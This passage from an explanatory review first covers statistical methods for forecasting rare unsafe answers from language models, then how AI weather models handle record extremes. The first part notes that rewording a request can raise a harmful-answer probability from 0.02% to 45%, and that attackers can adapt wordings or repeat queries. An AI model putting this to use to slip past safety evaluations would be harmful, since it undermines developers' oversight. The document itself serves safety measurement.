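| Chance of at least one unsafe answer (1,000 tests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000, so the forecast errors also have a bad tail. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 did better, with 86% within a factor of ten.

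The direction of an error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The extreme-value method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model.

The third forecast in the table covers risks spread over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing an unsafe answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one unsafe answer, although no single query looks dangerous.

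In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 complete answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for useful dangerous information. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but these probabilities were much higher, so large errors in orders of magnitude were less likely. The average absolute error was 17 percentage points, and the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

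A separate test used ordinary instructions instead of hostile requests. The language model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was an unwanted action, under up to 100,000 different instructions about its role. When no tested instruction had made the unwanted option more likely than not, forecasts of that option's highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the log-normal model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choices in artificial questions may differ from what it does in practice.

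### Estimating very small probabilities

Jones and colleagues relied on one specific answer because sampling complete answers takes a lot of compute. If the chance of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, a sample of 500 answers contains no harmful ones 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues reduce the compute needed by using importance sampling. They sample from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

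Suppose the altered model answers harmfully half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely as it was under the original model. In 500 samples, about 250 are harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000. The estimate is (250/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000, which is the original model's true rate of harmful answers.

To make the altered model, the researchers compute the average difference between the original model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add that difference to its activity as it writes. If the altered model differs too much from the original, a few answers get very large weights and the estimates become unreliable. To avoid this, the researchers blend the two models, or switch back to the original partway through an answer, and search for the settings that give the estimates that vary least.

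On the 313 requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. Across all tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Some estimates, such as one of 5 × 10⁻¹², are too small to check this way because 10,000 ordinary samples can't distinguish them from zero. The estimates can also be too low if the original model gives a kind of harmful answer that the altered model rarely gives. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering.

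They then used it to measure how much wording matters. Another language model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the most effective version raised it from 0.02% to 45%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the probability is also low when the same request is worded differently.

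Estimates for many queries can still be used to forecast the risk from new ones. If a share F of queries has a harm probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 99.9% and n = 1,000, this is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests and report that this estimate reliably predicted the risk in the other 70%. This was an easy test, because the random split put different wordings of the same requests in both parts, and the second part was little more than twice as large as the first.

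### Changed users and deliberate misuse

All these methods assume that the test cases are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive later. Suppose a developer sees no failures in 3,000 tests and concludes that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If one kind of query makes up 0.1% of the pool the tests were drawn from, there is a 5% chance that no test included it, so the model could fail on it every time without the developer noticing. If users later send that kind of query half the time, the failure rate becomes 50%.

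If a developer expects no kind of query to become more than ten times as common, they can allow for such changes by multiplying the bound by ten. Like the ambiguity sets that only reweight existing cases, this does not protect against entirely new queries.

Zollo and colleagues correct for a change in users when they have examples of the new queries but no scores for the answers. They train a classifier to distinguish old queries from new ones, use it to select old queries that resemble the new ones, and widen the bound to allow for the classifier's errors. They tried this with 40,000 scored ordinary queries and about 39,000 unscored queries that people wrote to provoke harmful answers.

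| Median toxicity on the hostile queries | Value |
|---|---|
| Bound from ordinary queries, uncorrected | 0.00078 |
| Corrected bound | 0.01541 |
| Observed | 0.00083 |

The uncorrected bound failed, while the corrected one held but was almost 19 times the observed value, even though it was for a median, which is much easier to estimate than a high quantile. The correction also assumes that similar queries get similarly toxic answers regardless of who sends them.

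Deliberate misuse violates the assumption of random sampling more severely. An attacker can keep revising the wordings that come closest to working, so the queries are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed distribution. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt, and they name changes in the queries as an open problem. An attacker can also repeat one query until a rare harmful answer appears.

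Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts with real queries after release, which would let a developer notice when the highest probabilities start to rise. This works better against gradual changes in use than against an attacker who finds a new method and needs it to succeed only once.

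## Evidence from weather forecasting: mean-trained models and record extremes

Weather services can compare every forecast with what happened a few days later, so they can judge rare failures from a large sample. A single year of global forecasts contains hundreds of thousands of cases in which the temperature or wind broke a local record.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the physics-based model researchers usually treat as the standard. Its high-resolution forecast, HRES, solves equations for the atmosphere and gives one possible course of the weather. ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. AI weather models instead learn from data. Developers trained the best-known ones, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, to minimise average squared or absolute error on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather.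 By 2023 these models matched or beat HRES on average error, but researchers still disagree about how well they forecast record-breaking weather.

### Why squared error smooths a forecast

Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns, each equally likely. It will raise the wind speed there by 10 metres per second and leave the other town calm.

| Forecast for the two towns | Expected total squared error |
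|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 100 |
| 0 and 0 | 100 |
| 5 and 5 | 50 |

A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong town has an error of 10 in both towns, a problem meteorologists call the double penalty. The forecast with the lowest expected error shows moderate wind in both towns, even though that can't happen.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, calculate how much smoothing is optimal. Take a weather variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a forecast with standard deviation s and correlation r with the outcome. The expected squared error is

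s² + 1 − 2sr,

which is lowest at s = r. At r = 0.5, reducing the forecast's standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 lowers the error from 1 to 0.75. If both are normally distributed, the outcome exceeds 2 about 2.3% of the time, but the smoothed forecast does so only about 0.003% of the time. Forecasts for later days have a lower correlation with the outcome, so the best forecast gets smoother the further ahead it looks.

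The mean of an ensemble is smooth for the same reason. If half the members put the storm over each town, their mean is the forecast of 5 and 5. Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues point out in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (2024) that at long range even a perfect model's single forecast has a root-mean-square error √2 times that of a perfect ensemble's mean. A single forecast can therefore score better at long range by varying less, but then it understates the chance of unlikely events.

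Brenowitz and colleagues tested this by combining nine forecasts from each model, started 12 hours apart. GraphCast's single forecasts had lower errors than Pangu-Weather's, but the two models' ensembles were about equally accurate, so much of GraphCast's lead seems to have come from smoothing.

### Changing the loss in one model

Subich and colleagues removed the incentive to smooth. The expected squared error can also be written as

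(s − 1)² + 2s(1 − r).

The first term measures whether the forecast varies by the right amount, and the second measures whether it varies in the right places. A model that can't raise r can still lower the second term by shrinking s. The new loss replaces s in that term with the larger of s² and 1, so shrinking no longer helps. At r = 0.5, the loss is 1 for a forecast with the full standard deviation and 1.25 for one with half that. The researchers apply the loss separately to weather patterns of each size, because small patterns are harder to predict.

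After GraphCast was briefly retrained with a different loss function, it could realistically represent features as small as 160 kilometres, compared with about 1,250 kilometres before. Its forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds also improved. The network and the source of its data stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the original loss had caused much of the smoothing in its forecasts.

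*Global Extreme Heat Forecasting Using Neural Weather Models* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which a network was trained to give large deviations more weight. It predicted temperatures above the 95% quantile 14 days ahead 4.5 times as often as a network trained on squared error. This count shows that its forecasts were less smooth, but not that the additional warnings were correct.

### Physics-based and AI forecasts of records

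Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind at a land location passed its 1979–2017 extreme for that calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

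Across all cases, the AI models mostly had lower errors than HRES. On record-breaking cases, HRES had lower errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), although its advantage shrank beyond five days. The results for 2018 were similar. The AI models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI models extrapolate poorly and behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme training values. Physical equations have no such cap. In its announcement of the study, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) quoted a co-author who called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events. But smoothing would produce the same pattern of errors even in a model that could extrapolate perfectly.

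### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only on the cases where an extreme occurred rewards exaggeration. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show this with an outcome that is the sum of a predictable part (variance 1/3) and an unpredictable part (variance 2/3). The perfect forecaster reports the predictable part, while the "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it.

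| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always forecasts the average, 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes. In most of those cases the unpredictable part was large, so adding 2.5 usually brings the forecast closer to the outcome. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a skilful forecaster judged only after disasters will look worse than one who always predicts disaster.

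In this example, the perfect forecast is on average one third of the outcome. It falls short by 1.33 when the outcome is 2 and by 2 when the outcome is 3. The shortfall grows in proportion to the outcome, much like the AI models' errors on records, even though nothing caps the forecast. HRES doesn't forecast a mean, so its forecasts vary more, which gives it an advantage when only records are scored.

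Zhang and colleagues recognised this problem, so they also compared false alarms and missed records at a range of warning thresholds, and errors in cases where both HRES and GraphCast forecast a record. HRES did better in these tests too, so the choice of cases may not explain all of its advantage.

### Scoring the false alarms as well

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including the previous study's lead author, scored the same forecasts in several ways. They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer AI model, Aurora, using forecasts up to ten days ahead from 708 start times in 2022. They again defined records by the extremes of 1979–2017.

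| Score | What it counts | Result on records |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on observed records | Records only | HRES generally best |
| Threshold-weighted squared error | Records and false alarms | HRES clearly worst at longer lead times |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS after recalibration | Records and false alarms | No consistent winner |

A threshold-weighted score covers every case but ignores differences below a threshold chosen in advance, here the old record. Suppose the record is 40°C.

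| Forecast | Observed | Ordinary squared error | Threshold-weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37°C | 39°C | 4 | 0 |
| 41°C | 43°C | 4 | 4 |
| 39°C | 41°C | 4 | 1 |
| 41°C | 39°C | 4 | 3 |

The third row is a missed record and the fourth is a false alarm. They are equally far from the threshold, but the false alarm gets three times the penalty because the mean is still a best forecast under this score. If there is a 30% chance of 43°C and a 70% chance of 38°C, the mean is 39.5°C. Any forecast of 40°C or less has an expected score of 2.7, while a forecast of 43°C has one of 14.7. The best forecast therefore doesn't show the 30% chance of beating the record by three degrees.

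Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that this arguably favours AI models trained on squared error and may not suit someone for whom missing a record is the more serious mistake. Scoring only the observed records has the opposite bias. The next table, calculated from their error rates over all lead times, shows where the two scores differ.

| For every 100 observed heat records | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | Aurora |
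|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly forecast | 53 | 30 | 18 | 27 |
| Missed | 47 | 70 | 82 | 73 |
| False alarms | 99 | 30 | 18 | 11 |

HRES correctly forecast about 26 more records than Aurora but raised about 88 more false alarms. Someone who acted on every forecast of a record would do better with HRES if a missed record did more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, and better with Aurora otherwise. For wind, HRES correctly forecast 38 of every 100 records, while Aurora correctly forecast only 10.

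### Miscalibration and information

A smoothed forecast can be miscalibrated and still distinguish dangerous days from ordinary ones. If the temperature averages 40°C on days when a model forecasts 36°C, a user can learn to treat a forecast of 36°C as a warning.

To measure this information, Biegert and colleagues converted each forecast into a distribution, based on the outcomes that followed similar forecasts from the same model at the same location. They required higher forecasts to give higher distributions. They then calculated the part of the CRPS above the record. On this score, HRES no longer led consistently, and Aurora did best for heat records ten days ahead.

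They also split the threshold-weighted squared error into information and miscalibration. The models had similar amounts of information, though Pangu-Weather had the least, and most of the difference between their errors came from miscalibration. HRES was the most miscalibrated at longer lead times, but this measure counts a forecast as calibrated only if it equals the mean outcome, which HRES isn't designed to forecast.

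A closely related study, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), used the same kind of recalibration and found that GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, including for records. Both studies measure potential accuracy, because they fit the recalibration to the same outcomes they use to score the forecasts. A weather service would have to fit it to earlier years, which contain few records at any one location.

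Recalibration also can't recover information about the spread of possible outcomes from the mean alone. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will certainly be 35°C in one city, and will be 30°C or 40°C with equal probability in another. A model that forecasts the mean gives 35°C for both, so no recalibration of that number can show which city might reach 40°C.

### Forecasting a whole distribution

Newer AI models can distinguish the two cities because they produce many possible forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. It compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, with and without a standard statistical correction of the ensemble's mean and spread.

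| | Physics ensemble | Corrected physics ensemble | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed records above every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 9–17% | 11–21% |
| Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | – | 14% | 24% | 21% |
| Observed records divided by number forecast | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.97 | about 0.95 |

The first row has ranges because the share varies with lead time. In about two fifths of record cases, no member of the original physics ensemble was as hot as the outcome. The AI ensembles are slightly larger, with 64 and 56 members compared with 50, but the difference is far too small to explain the gap.

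The first row counts only observed records, so an ensemble can improve its score by forecasting too many records. The corrected physics ensemble did as well as the AI models on this measure, but it forecast too many records (ratio 0.72). The Brier score also counts false alarms, and both AI models still scored clearly better on it. They forecast about the right number of records, with ratios near 1.

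In the July 2022 heatwave, for example, the temperature observed in London was higher than every member of the physics ensemble in forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI models still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. In Brussels, the AI models at first forecast too much heat and then corrected it, while the physics ensemble forecast too little at every lead time shown.

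Zhang and colleagues had expected AI models that forecast distributions to have similar trouble with records, because they learn from the same past weather. The results for heat count against this prediction. The AI models may still have difficulty extrapolating, but if so, it didn't make them worse than the physics ensemble.

### Further beyond the record

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested forecasts of records broken by larger margins. They compared four AI ensembles with the physics ensemble over land in 2022, on a coarser grid and up to ten days ahead. They measured each margin in standard deviations of the location's yearly extremes for that month, and scored the forecasts with the threshold-weighted CRPS, which penalizes both missed records and false alarms.

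| AI improvement over the physics ensemble for heat | Any record | Record beaten by two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Two days ahead | 18–34% | 55–62% |
| Ten days ahead | 2–10% | 26–46% |

The AI models' advantage grew with the margin by which the record was beaten, the opposite of what a cap would suggest. But only 28 observed cases beat the heat record by two standard deviations, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. Two days ahead, the physics ensemble forecast such extremes 8.3 times as often as they occurred, so the AI models improved on it largely by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 18% worse than the physics ensemble's. That comparison is subject to the forecaster's dilemma, but it means the large improvement in overall score isn't evidence that WeatherNext 2 forecast those cases better.

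For cold records beaten by two standard deviations, the AI models did better on the observed cases as well. WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted CRPS on these cases was about half that of the physics ensemble for forecasts two days ahead. For wind, one AI model beat the physics ensemble at every margin and lead time, two lost their advantage on the largest margins at longer lead times, and the fourth, a small version of the model behind WeatherGen, was worse throughout.

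### Which data count as the truth

Weather instruments don't cover every point on the globe, so these studies mostly treat an analysis, which combines observations with a physics model, as the truth. ERA5 is one analysis, and the starting conditions of HRES come from another. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

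The choice of reference dataset can reverse the ranking. Wessel and colleagues found that the AI models clearly beat the physics ensemble when scored against the HRES analysis, on which both AI models had been fine-tuned. Against ERA5 the results were mixed, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score on records for forecasts valid at midnight UTC. Van Velthoven and colleagues also rechecked the older models' two-day forecasts for 2020. On temperature records, the AI models had lower errors than HRES against ERA5, but HRES had the lowest errors against its own analysis. On observed wind records, HRES had lower errors against either dataset, so Zhang and colleagues' result is less sensitive to the choice of reference for wind than for temperature.

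Weather station measurements provide a more independent check, although both analyses use them. At 5,778 stations, Wessel and colleagues found that 50–52% of heat records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. The AI models' advantage was much smaller here than against the HRES analysis.

Both studies of distribution forecasts and the study by Biegert and colleagues are preprints whose main results come from 2022 alone. A year contains many records but far fewer separate heatwaves, so another year could give different results. ECMWF has also increased the resolution of its ensemble since then.

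### Averaging in training and averaging in the forecast

The AI ensembles also learned by minimising an average loss, and their training didn't single out records. WeatherNext 2 minimises the average CRPS, which is lowest when the forecast distribution matches the true one, including its tail. WeatherGen uses squared error to learn how to remove random noise step by step. Different starting noise gives different forecasts, so each forecast is a sample of possible weather instead of the mean.

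Averaging over training cases therefore doesn't have to erase the tail if the model outputs a distribution, but forecasting a single mean does erase it. Physics forecasts, which use no AI, show the same effect. HRES was above the mean of the physics ensemble on more than 80% of observed heat records and had much lower errors on them, although both come from the same forecasting system. Choosing only observed records favours HRES, but its higher forecasts also show how far averaging had pulled down the ensemble mean.

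Two other studies of AI models support this distinction. In *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024), each member of an AI ensemble kept the same amount of fine detail throughout the forecast, while the ensemble mean lost detail as lead time increased. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports that a member from a model trained on the CRPS showed no visible blurring after 60 days, but this is based on inspecting a single forecast.

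The comparisons on record extremes don't isolate the effect of forecasting a distribution, because the newer models also differ from GraphCast and Pangu-Weather in design and training data. A cleaner test would be to train one network twice on the same data, once to forecast the mean and once to forecast a distribution, and compare how well the two versions forecast record extremes.

Averaging can also hide extremes from users after the model has forecast them. If six of an ensemble's 64 members exceed the local temperature record, the ensemble gives about a 9% chance of a new record, but a service that publishes only the average of the 64 temperatures may report an ordinary hot day.
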